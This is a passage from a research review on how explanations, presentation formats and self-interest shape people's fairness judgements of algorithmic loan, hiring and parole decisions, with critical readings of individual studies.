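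Such a change can be innocent, because including attitudes towards race makes other effects easier to detect if those attitudes account for much of the variation in ratings. But a finding that appears under only one of two reasonable analyses needs to be replicated with the analysis fixed in advance. Until then, it is only a promising idea with a clear mechanism. The participants were also not defendants or judges, and a wrong prediction would not have harmed them.

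The low ratings for past cases look more dependable. Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people to compare explanations of a refused home loan, and report that participants thought past-case explanations less fair, as Dodge and colleagues also found. The side-by-side study by Binns and colleagues showed the same tendency, which has therefore appeared in three samples, covering loans, insurance and criminal risk.

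A lower fairness rating may not be more accurate. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of XAI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) identifies seven typical claims in 175 papers about how explanations benefit fairness, and raises important caveats about them.

### Does more information make a decision seem fairer?

A lender can combine several styles of explanation, as Schoeffer and colleagues did. They trained a model on 70% of 480 past home-loan applications and drew the cases for their study from the rest. One applicant the model refused was an unmarried man with an income of $3,069 a month and a good credit history. He wanted to borrow $71,000 over 480 months for a property in a city.

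Some participants saw only the 11 features that the model used, with this applicant's values. Others also saw the features ranked by importance. A program calculated the ranking by shuffling one feature's values at a time among the applicants and checking how much worse the predictions became. Credit history ranked first and gender last. The remaining participants saw all of this and three changes, any one of which would have secured the loan: a co-applicant earning at least $800 a month, a term of 408 months or less, or a rural property.

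The ranking is a global explanation, so it does not explain why the model refused this applicant. Credit history was the most important feature, and his was good. He learns much more from the three changes, although some participants in the study objected that location should not matter.

The researchers chose the changes from features that, according to a survey of 20 researchers, applicants could act on. This makes the advice more useful, but participants could not read that the applicant would have got the loan as a woman, even though gender was one of the model's features. The same rule would have excluded the flip explanations that exposed the role of race in the study by Dodge and colleagues.

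The 2021 study was a pilot with 58 participants. In a larger follow-up, *There Is Not Enough Information*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) analysed answers from 397 people and added a group that was told only about the refusal. The scores below are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Information shown | Pilot: procedural fairness | Pilot: informational fairness | Main study: informational fairness | Main study: trustworthiness |
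|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | Not tested | Not tested | 2.71 | 3.01 |
| Features and values | 3.28 | 2.79 | 2.93 | 3.10 |
| The same, plus order of importance | 3.40 | 3.33 | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| The same, plus three changes | 3.91 | 3.92 | 3.68 | 3.51 |

Ratings of informational fairness rose with each addition to the explanation. In the main study, every increase was significant except the one from a bare refusal to a list of features. This should concern lenders that explain decisions only by listing the data they used. The share of people who felt they lacked information to judge the system's fairness fell from 79% with a bare refusal to 22% with the fullest explanation.

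The table contains much less evidence about whether people thought the process itself was fair. Only the pilot measured this, and the one significant difference was between the shortest and the fullest explanation (p = 0.040). That difference became marginal once the researchers accounted for participants' gender. The main study dropped the question, and Schoeffer and colleagues state explicitly that their measure of informational fairness does not assess whether the system is actually fair.

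These studies also don't isolate the effect of the amount of information. The three changes always came last, on top of everything else, so their effect may come from showing what would flip the decision and not from the extra length. The researchers' original design included a group that would see only the changes, which could have separated the two effects, but they left this group out of both the pilot and the main study.

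More information increased trust in the system overall because people felt better informed. Once the analysis accounted for that feeling, more information had a small negative effect on trust. Participants' comments suggest that one reason may be that a list of features answered some questions but raised others, such as why the model considered these features and not what the applicant wanted the money for. Even with the fullest explanation, one participant who thought it unfair to use gender complained of not knowing how much it affected the outcome. The explanation ranked gender last, but the ranking did not show whether its influence was small or only smaller than that of the other features.

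People who said they knew more about AI rated informational fairness higher. They may learn more from the same explanation. If so, developers who test an explanation on their colleagues will overestimate how well it informs everyone else.

### The outcome and the decision-maker

In the loan and insurance experiments described so far, the decision always went against the applicant. That makes the explanations easier to compare, but it hides the effect of the outcome, which may be larger. In *Fairness, explainability and in-between*, Shulner-Tal and colleagues (2022) varied the explanation and also examined the role of the outcome. According to Rasel and colleagues, each participant saw one of five explanations. Four were in the styles defined above, and the fifth, a certification-based explanation, gave the findings of an audit of the system.

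Explanations generally helped people understand the outcome, and some styles helped more than others. But perceived fairness depended mainly on the outcome. This fits the small effects that Binns and colleagues found when people saw only one style. It also means a bank could not tell from higher fairness ratings whether its explanations had improved or it had approved more loans. Shulner-Tal and colleagues warn that explanations may raise perceived fairness regardless of how fair a system is.

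Who made the decision may also matter, though the evidence conflicts. In *Perceptions of Fairness and Trustworthiness Based on Explanations*, Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl gave 196 people the fullest version of their loan explanation. Half read that an automated system had refused the applicant, and half read that a person had. The automated decision scored higher on informational fairness (3.68 against 3.47, p = 0.017), although the researchers had expected people to prefer the human. Trustworthiness did not differ significantly. The difference in informational fairness was significant only among people who knew more about AI.

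In contrast, *Who Made That Decision and Why?* reports that knowing an AI system had made the decision lowered perceived fairness, in an experiment that also varied the decision-maker, the outcome and the style of explanation. Differences between the two studies could account for this. The loan study concerned refused loans and measured only whether people felt well informed, while this experiment concerned favourable and unfavourable recommendations about candidates. A person may think a computer's explanation is fuller than a loan officer's would be and still prefer the loan officer to decide.

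### Explanations and the chance to object

Applicants often want an explanation so they can do something about the decision. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, criticises most earlier studies for treating explanations as ends in themselves. She proposes studying them together with the right to contest a decision, which would also require explaining why the organisation built and deployed the system as it did.

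In a preliminary study by Yurrita and colleagues with 58 people, an explanation that showed both how features influenced the decision and what changes would flip it won 43% of the votes for best overall. No other option got more than 16%. Participants also rated this combination best for understanding, acting on and contesting the decision. Explanations based on past cases got less than 9% of the votes for easiest to act on.

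In the main experiment, 267 people each read about Kim, whom a bank had refused a loan. The text varied in four ways:

- Kim received the combined explanation or none, though everyone saw what information the bank had asked for.
- The system worked alone, or a bank employee checked cases in which it had low confidence.
- Kim could not appeal, could object and send more information to the same decision-maker, or could ask for a fresh decision by a different person.
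- The loan was for a house or for a holiday.

These options make 24 versions of the story. Yurrita and colleagues published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. They also set a strict significance threshold of p < 0.0045 because they were testing 11 hypotheses. These precautions make theirs the most carefully designed experiment of the group.

Explanations had a large effect on ratings of informational fairness, and the chance to appeal had a clear effect on ratings of procedural fairness (both p < 0.001). Explanations had little effect on procedural fairness. They seemed to affect only one of the seven statements about the procedure, the one about consistency, perhaps because a list of what influenced the decision makes it clear that the bank applies the same rules to everyone.

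Overall fairness ratings were much more closely linked to procedural fairness than to informational fairness. A one-point difference in the procedural rating went with a 0.87-point difference in the overall rating, compared with 0.27 points for the informational rating. The same people answered all the questions in one sitting, so these figures don't prove that improving the procedure would improve the overall rating. But they do suggest that a bank that wants people to regard its decisions as fair should focus more on its appeals process than on the wording of its refusals.

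Human oversight made no detectable difference to fairness ratings. The data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect on procedural fairness as if it had one. In an exploratory analysis, people saw the process as slightly less consistent and more biased when an employee was involved. These results apply to a limited form of oversight, in which a person steps in only when the system is unsure. In their comments, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement than the story they read included, such as a conversation with someone at the bank.

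An appeal helped, but participants on average still did not think that Kim had a voice in the process. On a scale from −3 to 3, their average rating was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 when Kim could object to the original decision and −0.65 when a different person would decide afresh. They also doubted that Kim could influence the outcome, with averages below −1 in all three groups.

Some of this may come from the format. Kim's explanation, like those in the loan studies by Schoeffer and colleagues, was a fixed text, so nobody could ask the bank a follow-up question or point out a mistake and see what happened. In a later study, *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found that to contest a decision, decision subjects wanted to work with others to make sense of it, to have support when they objected, and to know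 who was responsible.

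## Whether explanations help people detect unfair decisions

Most of the loan studies measured how fair people thought a decision was, not whether they were right. An explanation can raise fairness ratings just by being there, or lower them by mentioning gender, without making them more accurate. Testing accuracy requires a standard to compare the ratings with.

### What counts as success

One reasonable standard for explanations is that people who see them should rate unfair models lower than fair ones. Deck and colleagues argue that explanations should often aim for such calibrated judgement rather than high ratings. An explanation fails this standard if it makes every model look fairer or every model look less fair.

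People who can overrule the AI, such as loan officers, also need to overrule its wrong recommendations and keep the right ones, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Suppose an officer reviews 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and overrules 20. If she overrules the 20 wrong ones, every final decision is right. If she picks 20 at random, she will on average correct 4 mistakes and spoil 16 good decisions, leaving 68 right. She overrules the AI equally often in both cases, so the number of overrides alone doesn't show whether her reliance is appropriate.

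An explanation can improve people's accuracy without helping them spot mistakes, if it persuades them to follow a fairly accurate AI more often. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises this concern about studies that found gains from explanations, and reports that explanations have often failed to help people rely on AI appropriately and have sometimes made their reliance worse.

### Highlighted words and overruled recommendations

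*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) reports the most direct test of both standards. In the study, 600 members of the public read 14 short online biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. They saw an AI recommendation each time and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. Recruiting software has to make similar guesses before it can show people suitable vacancies.

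The AI was right about eight people and wrong about six. All six errors followed gender stereotypes. The AI labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

One group saw only the recommendations. A second group also saw highlights on task-related words that had influenced the AI, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten". The third saw highlights on gender-related words instead, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", and less obvious ones such as "dance" and "engineering". The highlights came from two real models trained on separate vocabularies. The researchers chose biographies on which both models gave the same answer, so any difference between the groups came from the explanations.

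| Result | No explanation | Task-related words | Gender-related words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fairness rating (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Gap between women and men in how often participants took professors for teachers | 19.3 points | Wider | 9.7 points |

People who saw gender-related words thought the AI was less fair and overruled it more often. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports an increase of 4.5 percentage points. But they were no better at choosing which recommendations to overrule. The differences in accuracy were not significant, and accepting every recommendation would have given a score of 57%, about the same as the participants'.

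Even so, the gap between women and men halved. This can happen without better judgement. Suppose an AI labels eight women as teachers, although four are professors, and a reviewer who suspects bias changes four of the labels at random. On average, two of the changes are right and two are wrong, so there are still four errors, but only two professors miss out on suitable vacancies instead of four. In the experiment, people who saw gender-related words mistook fewer women professors and more men professors for teachers. Task-related words had the opposite effect and widened the gap.

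Someone who cares mainly about equal error rates could welcome the first of these results, but it depended on the AI's errors following the stereotype. The researchers had deliberately left out errors in the other direction. If a model already mistook too many women for professors, the same suspicion would probably widen the gap.

The ratings are also hard to defend as judgements of outcomes. They differed by a full point, even though the two models gave identical recommendations on these biographies and any measure based on outcomes would score them the same. The lower rating makes more sense as a judgement of the procedure, because that model did rely on gendered words. But participants who saw task-related words gave a fairly good rating to an AI whose mistakes all fitted a stereotype.

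Schoeffer and colleagues found that participants who rated the AI as less fair overruled it more often. Those who thought it least fair rejected 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who thought it fairest. Participants who gave lower ratings overruled more of the AI's wrong recommendations, but also more of its correct ones. Participants rated fairness after the task, so they may have based their ratings partly on how often they had disagreed with the AI.

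### Bias that runs through a proxy

Readers can easily recognise a reference to gender when an explanation highlights the word "she", but indirect links to a group are harder to spot. Suppose a lender's model ignores group membership but subtracts 0.8 from the score of anyone living in a certain postcode, where 70% of group B and 10% of group A live. This lowers the average score by 0.56 in group B and 0.08 in group A. An explanation of one refusal would show only "postcode: −0.8", so the reader would have to know who lives there to notice the unequal effect.

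In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested whether people make this connection. They took real records from Prosper, a lending website, and added an invented gender for each borrower so that women appeared less likely to repay on time. One version of their AI used gender directly, while the other used the borrower's university, with women's colleges acting as a proxy for gender.

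Each of the 350 participants predicted whether ten applicants would repay on time and could see the AI's prediction for each applicant. The AI predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women, a disparate impact ratio of 0.67. Some participants also saw a bar for each feature, showing how strongly that feature had influenced the prediction and in which direction.

The researchers then told all the participants that the AI had failed the 80% rule and gave them ten more applicants. Some of those whose AI used university also saw a chart showing which colleges were associated with women. The others got only a general warning about proxies, with postcodes and race as the example.

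The table shows changes in the fairness rating, on a five-point scale, and in the disparate impact ratio of participants' own decisions. "None" means no statistically significant change.

| What changed | AI used gender: rating | AI used gender: ratio | AI used university: rating | AI used university: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation added | −0.89 | −0.13 | None | −0.10 |
| Bias disclosed, no explanation | None | None | None | None |
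| Bias and college link disclosed, no explanation | Not tested | Not tested | −0.42 | None |
| Bias disclosed, with explanation | None | None | −0.43 | +0.10 |
| Bias and college link disclosed, with explanation | Not tested | Not tested | −0.66 | +0.16 |
| Explanation and all disclosures, compared with neither | −1.01 | None | −0.46 | None |

Explanations helped people notice the bias when the AI used gender but not when it used university. In both cases, though, people who saw explanations made less equal decisions, accepting fewer women by 13 percentage points with the gender model and 7 with the university model. Evidently, people still followed the AI after noticing that it was unfair.

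Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise a biased prediction. Participants' comments fit this account. Some people who saw a negative bar beside a women's college wrote that the applicant had not gone to a good college, although the researchers had picked colleges with similar national rankings.

Disclosing the link between colleges and gender helped people recognise the bias, with or without an explanation. It led to more equal decisions only when people also had explanations. Explanations alone had made decisions less equal, and adding every disclosure made them about as equal as those of people with neither. Some participants could not remember which colleges were which, and another wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

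Two features of the design limit these conclusions. All participants learned about the bias before the second set of applicants, so there was no comparison group for measuring the effect of practice alone. The researchers had also built the data so that women repaid on time less often. Following the biased AI therefore raised estimated accuracy, by 4 points with the gender model and 2 with the university model, which a lender might consider an improvement. This is the familiar conflict between demographic parity and accuracy when groups repay at different rates.

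Showing people that an AI uses gender had different effects in the two experiments. In the biography study, people overruled the AI more, often in women's favour, while in the loan study they accepted fewer women. One possible reason is that a bar indicating that being male makes repayment more likely looks like evidence about the applicant, whereas a highlighted pronoun looks like a silly way to identify a professor. Designers therefore cannot assume that revealing the use of a protected attribute will lead to fairer decisions.

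### Why a list of features is weak evidence

Deck and colleagues had expected trouble of this sort. Their survey raises an objection to each of the seven claims it identifies.

| Claim: explanations … | Main objection |
|---|---|
| promote fairness in general | There are many kinds of fairness, and people can understand a model perfectly and still find it unfair |
| show whether a model meets a formal standard | The weight on a protected attribute does not settle this |
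| reveal where unfairness comes from | Someone must first define unfairness, often with debatable causal assumptions |
| help people reduce unfairness | Removing a protected attribute leaves proxies and can hurt the group it was meant to protect |
| inform people's judgements | Even accurate explanations can mislead people who do not understand them |
| improve perceived fairness | Higher ratings are no benefit if the system is unfair |
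| let people apply their own idea of fairness | The usual explanations do not give them the information they need |

The second objection matters most for fairness-evaluation tools. A model that gives gender no weight can still treat women worse through proxies. A model can also use a protected attribute to make outcomes more equal. The lender in the earlier example could reach demographic parity by approving 14 more people in group B, but to do so without changing its decisions about group A, its model would have to use group membership or a proxy for it. An explanation would then show the model using a protected attribute because the lender had equalised the approval rates.

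Using such an attribute can also make predictions fairer to a disadvantaged group. Deck and colleagues give the example of university admission tests, which richer applicants can afford to retake and get coaching for. The same score may therefore mean different things for different groups, and a model that ignores group membership can't adjust for this. People may still object to any use of race or gender on principle, and the law may forbid it, but an explanation can't provide the moral or legal basis for those objections.

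Explanations can also conceal a model's reliance on protected attributes, as Schoeffer and colleagues note.

According to the survey, anyone who claims that explanations have a benefit should specify the type of explanation, the kind of fairness it serves, how it does so and for whom. The survey does not conclude that explanations are useless. Its literature search dates from September 2022, so it is a better guide to the benefits researchers had promised by then than to later experiments.

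### The case for explanations

The best reply to these criticisms is that outcome measures can also miss unfairness. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of over 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that a model can meet every standard fairness criterion in its outputs and still reason unfairly. A lender that weighs missed payments and one that weighs postcodes can have the same approval rates, so someone has to look at how the models reach their decisions. But Popoola and Sheppard also discuss the drawbacks of explanations computed after a model is built, so their argument supports inspecting a model's reasoning more than it supports the usual ways of displaying it.

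Another reply is that people ignore explanations when using them is not worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, and they found that in some situations explanations did make people less likely to accept wrong answers. This suggests that an explanation should make a recommendation easier to check. For example, a bar beside a college's name does little to help anyone check whether a loan applicant will repay.

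A designer could also explain the AI's bias instead of the features. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 Americans, half of them Black and half white, to grant or deny parole to fictional candidates. They based the candidates on criminal records from Broward County, Florida, but assigned each criminal history equally to Black and white men and women. Each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with AI recommendations, and another 32 with recommendations and a chart showing how strongly the AI was biased and against whom. The order varied between participants.

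The AI was simulated. Its recommendations were right half the time, and its bias figures were randomly generated. Participants' accuracy stayed near 60% in all three conditions. But the average gap between a participant's denial rates for Black and white candidates fell from 27.1 points when participants decided alone to 18.8 with recommendations and 14.4 with the bias chart. Daish and colleagues conclude that the chart made decisions fairer.

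The different numbers of cases undermine that conclusion. The researchers measured the size of each person's gap regardless of its direction, so chance differences could not cancel out, and these are larger when there are fewer cases. People who tossed a coin for every candidate would show average gaps of 27.3 points over 8 cases, 19.6 over 16 and 14.0 over 32, which are almost exactly the reported figures. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers would not distort the results, but the close match with coin-tossing is a strong reason to doubt that. Showing people a model's bias is still a sensible idea, and repeating the study with equal numbers of cases would test it much better.

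### IFAC, a classifier that hands over doubtful cases

IFAC is a selective classifier, a program that can withhold a decision. It gives reviewers evidence of how the model treated similar people from other groups. In *A GUI for the Fair & Explainable Selective Classifier IFAC*, Lenders, Pellungrini and Giannotti (2025) built a screen that shows IFAC's reasons. Their prototype predicts whether people have high or low incomes and treats white men as the favoured group.

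IFAC first searches for combinations of group and qualifications that go with unusually bad predictions. For each combination it calculates

extra risk = (share predicted low income in the group) − (share predicted low income among similarly qualified people outside it)

In one example, the model predicted a low income for every white woman with an associate degree (a two-year college qualification) who worked more than 50 hours a week. The comparison figure was 32%, so the extra risk was 0.68. The prototype flags combinations with an extra risk above 0.4 that also pass a statistical significance test.

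Anyone in a flagged combination then gets an individual check, called situation testing:

discrimination score = (share predicted high income among the 5 most similar white men) − (share predicted high income among the 5 most similar people from other groups)

A score above 0.2 counts as unfair. With five people on each side, the score changes in steps of 0.2, so a difference of two people is enough to flag someone. The next step also depends on the model's confidence.

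| | Model is confident | Model is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of unfairness | Keep the prediction | Decline to decide |
| Signs of unfairness | Decline to decide | Reverse the prediction |

IFAC refers only some suspicious cases to a person. When the model's confidence is low and the prediction looks unfair, IFAC changes the prediction without referring the case. The system's owner also limits how many cases IFAC can refer. In the prototype, the limit is 20% of cases, with 90% of that quota reserved for suspected unfairness.

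In one case, IFAC referred a married woman in her fifties who worked in medical services to a reviewer. The model had confidently predicted that she had a low income, but her discrimination score was 0.8. The screen lists the ten similar people used to calculate that score and marks every difference from her in orange. Some of the white men on the list had other occupations or were a different age. The reviewer must decide whether those differences justify the model's prediction, and might want to know her exact job first.

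A comparison of similar cases is closer to what a reviewer needs than a list of feature weights, because it can reveal unequal treatment even when the model relies on a proxy. But which cases count as similar depends on the features the program compares, and the screen cannot show the woman's actual income.

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), which introduced IFAC, concludes that the method's explanations can help reviewers make fairer decisions. Lenders and colleagues report no test of the screen with users, who can view the cases but not yet change any decisions. The biography experiment suggests that reviewers who know IFAC has flagged a case as unfair may reverse the prediction whether or not it was right. Researchers who test the screen should therefore count the correct predictions that reviewers reverse as well as the wrong ones they fix.

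### When a language model writes the explanation

A lender that uses logistic regression can calculate exactly how much each feature added to a score, while a language model that screens job applications can write fluent reasons for a rejection that may have had other causes.

Explanations may also be better for some groups than for others. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two equally qualified candidates whom a model rejects. One explanation recommends reconsidering the candidate once a particular gap has been addressed, while the other says only that the candidate does not appear to meet the requirements. Both candidates are rejected, so no measure of outcomes would detect a difference, but only the first learns what to improve or dispute. Neither could discover this difference from their own explanation. An auditor would have to compare many explanations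 given to people with similar qualifications, much as IFAC compares predictions.

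## How layout, wording and the rater's own stake affect judgements

Fairness ratings of the same model can change with how a tool presents a fact about it, such as in a sentence, a chart or a warning, and with the rater's own reasons to like or dislike the result. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) draws on a theory from psychology to explain why. People who think hard about the available information base their judgement on it, while others rely on superficial cues and simple rules. Someone rating her tenth loan decision in a row may well rely on cues.

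### Text or a scatterplot

*Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors* (van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues, 2021) compared two common formats by asking 80 American crowd workers which features a model should use. Half saw scatterplots with a dot for each past case, and half read a short summary of the same data. Within each half, some people saw the cases split by outcome, such as loans repaid and not repaid, and others saw them all together. Each person made five judgements about a loan model and five about a model that predicts reoffending. The researchers dropped five people who had misunderstood the background information.

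People accepted more features overall when they read text. Text made them more willing to accept features specific to the decision, such as the loan amount or the number of past convictions, but less willing to accept age. For the loan model, the published coefficients imply that text roughly doubled the odds of accepting the loan amount and cut the odds of accepting age by more than half. Because the effect varies by feature, a designer can't correct for the format by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

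Splitting the cases by outcome made people less willing to accept features in the reoffending model but made no difference for loans. People who saw scatterplots split by outcome were the least confident in their answers, and one called the graphs "incredibly difficult for me to decipher".

The study had only about 20 people for each combination of format and outcome. The loan data contained no ages, so van Berkel and colleagues created them by rescaling the applicants' incomes. Any link shown on the screen between age and repayment was therefore a link between income and repayment.

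### Numbers in a sentence or a bar chart

Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, had people choose between two automated investors, using imaginary money. For example, one investor returned 50% to both men and women, while the other returned 40% to men and 80% to women. The biased investor always had the higher average return, so choosing the fair one meant giving up some profit overall.

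In the first experiment, 1,326 people made 48 choices each, with the returns shown either in text or in bar charts. They chose the fair investor 49.8% of the time with text and 34.8% with charts. Gaba and colleagues suggest that written numbers make it easier to work out the gap between men's and women's returns, while a chart draws attention to the tallest bar. Participants' comments fit this account, because people who saw charts more often said they had picked whichever investor paid their own gender most.

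The second experiment tested eight wordings and four chart styles on another 410 people. Colour, orientation and most changes of wording made little difference. The advantage of text disappeared, with people choosing the fair investor 42.7% of the time with charts and 41.0% with text. Gaba and colleagues do not see this as a contradiction, because the first experiment used a wide range of gaps between men and women and the second used only two sizes. That is a good reason not to compare the two averages directly. It also means that the benefit of text depends on the numbers shown, so text cannot be recommended in every case.

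The second experiment is not evidence in favour of charts either. The difference was statistically significant only because the test treated thousands of computer-generated resamples of the 410 people's answers as data. With enough resamples, almost any difference would be significant in such a test.

These choices also reflect more than perceived fairness, because a person can see that an investor is biased and still want the higher return. Charts may even be better than text for teaching people what a fairness measure means. In *Exploring Visualization for Fairness in AI Education*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues taught 413 people about disparate impact and found that static and interactive charts both improved recall more than text with plain images did. Only 13% of participants used the interactive features.

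### A new layout compared with a fairer model

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) measured how much people's judgements shifted with layout and with a real change in the model, which makes the size of the layout effect easier to judge. Each of the 818 participants looked at explanations of seven loan decisions and answered questions about understanding, bias and trust. The table gives effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

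| Change | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values added to a chart | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Biased model replaced by a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Same biased model on a more complex screen | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The biased model approved loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Replacing it with a model trained to approve men and women at similar rates lowered perceived bias by 0.33. Changing only the interface lowered it by 0.27. People understood the model almost equally well with both interfaces.

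On the complex screen, people could hover over a feature to see how the prediction would change if that feature changed. The loan officers who helped design FairHIL had asked for a what-if function like this, and it ought to make bias easier to find. But the simpler screen lacked axes as well as this function, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered.

The comparison probably understates how much a real improvement in fairness affects people's judgements. Participants saw individual cases but never the approval rates, so they had little chance to notice that the fairer model had closed a gap of more than 20 points. Some called even the fairer model discriminatory because age and sex appeared on the screen. The bias score also included complaints about missing or unnecessary features, which may be unrelated to bias.

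### Notices that inform and notices that steer

In their last experiment, Gaba and colleagues put the label "This robot is unfair to a specific gender" above one of the bar charts. Without a label, the 209 participants chose the fair investor 38.0% of the time. That rose to 54.2% when the label was on the biased investor and fell to 25.4% when it was falsely placed on the fair one, even though the bars directly below it were the same height for men and women.

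A notice can also affect the models that people build. In *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows*, Li and Toxtli-Hernández (2026) gave people with no special training ten minutes to build the best-performing loan model they could from 10,000 American mortgage records. Participants ticked the features they wanted, picked one of three types of model and pressed a button to train it.

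Half the participants saw only performance scores. The others also got a notice whenever they ticked race, gender or ethnicity: "Caution: You have selected training fields that can potentially introduce bias into the model." They could ignore it. After training, they also saw a chart of each group's true positive rate, the rate that equal opportunity compares.

| Average result | Performance scores only | With notice and chart | p-value |
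|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive features used (of 3) | 2.35 | 1.12 | 0.002 |
| Equal-opportunity gap | 14.2 points | 4.7 points | 0.003 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 72.1 | 68.0 | 0.27 |
| Moral acceptability of own model (1 to 7) | 3.60 | 3.05 | 0.09 |

The gap is the largest difference between any two groups within the same category, whether race, gender or ethnicity. One sentence and a simple chart cut it by two thirds, which is impressive, but the result comes from only 34 people, 17 in each condition. Li and Toxtli-Hernández recruited 48 and excluded 14 who failed attention checks or did not follow the instructions. With so few people, a handful of unusual models can change an average a lot, and the true effect could be much smaller.

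The sample is also too small to show that the additions did no harm. The usability scores are compatible with anything from a slight improvement to a drop of about 12 points. Participants were trying to build an accurate model, but the paper does not report how accurate the final models were, so it is unclear how much accuracy, if any, was lost in narrowing the gap.

It is harder to tell whether the notice informed people or steered them. It appears whenever someone ticks race, regardless of how race affects that particular model, so it contains no information about the model. The drop in sensitive features mostly shows that people followed the notice. Its advice will often be good, but removing a protected attribute can backfire, as Deck and colleagues warned. The chart, in contrast, shows results for the model the person has just trained, and could reveal that removing race had widened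 the gap.

Because everyone in the second group got both the notice and the chart, the study can't separate their effects. A better test would give some people only the notice and others only the chart, and include data in which removing race widens the gap. With that data, people using the chart would put race back in, while people obeying the notice would leave it out.

If anything, people who had built fairer models rated them as less morally acceptable, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use such ratings to find fair models. Li and Toxtli-Hernández interpret this as healthy caution in people who had seen the disparities, but it may also be chance.

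### A decision in the rater's favour

People who rate decisions about themselves have a stake in the result. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) compared the effect of that stake with that of bias against groups. They analysed responses from 579 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The workers read about a new algorithm for awarding the site's "Master" qualification, which gives access to better-paid work.

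Some workers saw a table in which the algorithm made errors about 6% of the time for every group. Others saw very unequal error rates, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. Each worker was then told, at random, that the algorithm had passed or failed them, and answered six questions about fairness on a seven-point scale.

Failing lowered the average rating by 1.03 points, while the unequal error rates lowered it by 0.40. Workers who failed gave lower ratings even if they had expected to fail.

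Self-interest is the obvious explanation, but a worker who knows her work is good could also reasonably take a fail as evidence that the algorithm makes mistakes. The size of the contrast depends on the error rates that Wang and colleagues chose. The table did not show whether the errors were wrongful passes or wrongful fails, and a table of wrongful fails might have bothered people more.

Even so, the two figures show how easily an average rating can mislead. Suppose model X is biased and approves 80% of the people who rate it, while model Y is unbiased and approves 40%. If a refusal costs a model 1 point and bias costs it 0.4, the ratings might look like this:

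| Model | Rating from approved people | Rating from refused people | Share approved | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (biased) | 4.6 | 3.6 | 80% | 4.4 |
| Y (unbiased) | 5.0 | 4.0 | 40% | 4.4 |

The models' average ratings are equal, although both approved and refused people rate the biased model lower. If X approved any more people, its average rating would be higher than the other model's.

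A stake also matters when people only imagine the result. In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, participants saw much less bias in a model if they thought it would give them a loan, or would be right to refuse them one (d = −0.98). This is a correlation, and it may arise because people who see little bias are readier to accept a refusal. Gaba and colleagues have firmer evidence because they varied whom people were investing for. People investing for themselves chose the fair investor 22% of the time when the biased one favoured their own gender and 59% when it favoured the other, a difference of 37 points. When they invested for a client whose gender they did not know, the difference was 12 points.

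Bias against a person's own group can lower their fairness ratings without changing their behaviour. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which a total of 1,497 people applied repeatedly for simulated business loans. After each round, they saw how the model had treated their group and the other one. They rated the model less fair when it disadvantaged their own group, but they were just as willing to keep applying and to pay to improve their credit scores. A lender therefore can't treat repeat applications as a sign that customers find its decisions fair.

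### Gender, education and experience with AI

Studies disagree too much about which groups give lower fairness ratings to predict which groups will do so with a new tool. In the experiment by van Berkel and colleagues, women gave the features an average fairness rating of 53 out of 100, and men 65. More educated people also gave lower ratings. Wang and colleagues found no overall difference by gender or education, but failing lowered women's ratings more than men's, and lowered ratings much more among people without a bachelor's degree than among people with a postgraduate degree.

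Participants in one experiment judged whether a model should use a feature, while workers in the other rated an algorithm that had just passed or failed them. This difference may explain why the two experiments' results conflict.

The effect of experience with technology is also hard to interpret. In the study by Wang and colleagues, workers with low computer literacy rated the algorithm 0.29 points lower. But such studies usually rely on people describing their own skills. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), 52 of 85 participants rated their machine learning expertise in the top three of seven levels. The researchers then decided not to compare experts with novices, because people who know little about a subject may overrate their knowledge.

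Reviews support the view that raters differ but offer little detail. Rasel and colleagues list gender, race, education and technical literacy among the traits that may influence fairness judgements. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and concluded that the effects of such traits vary with the social context and the type of AI. Only 18 of those studies dealt with automated decision-making.

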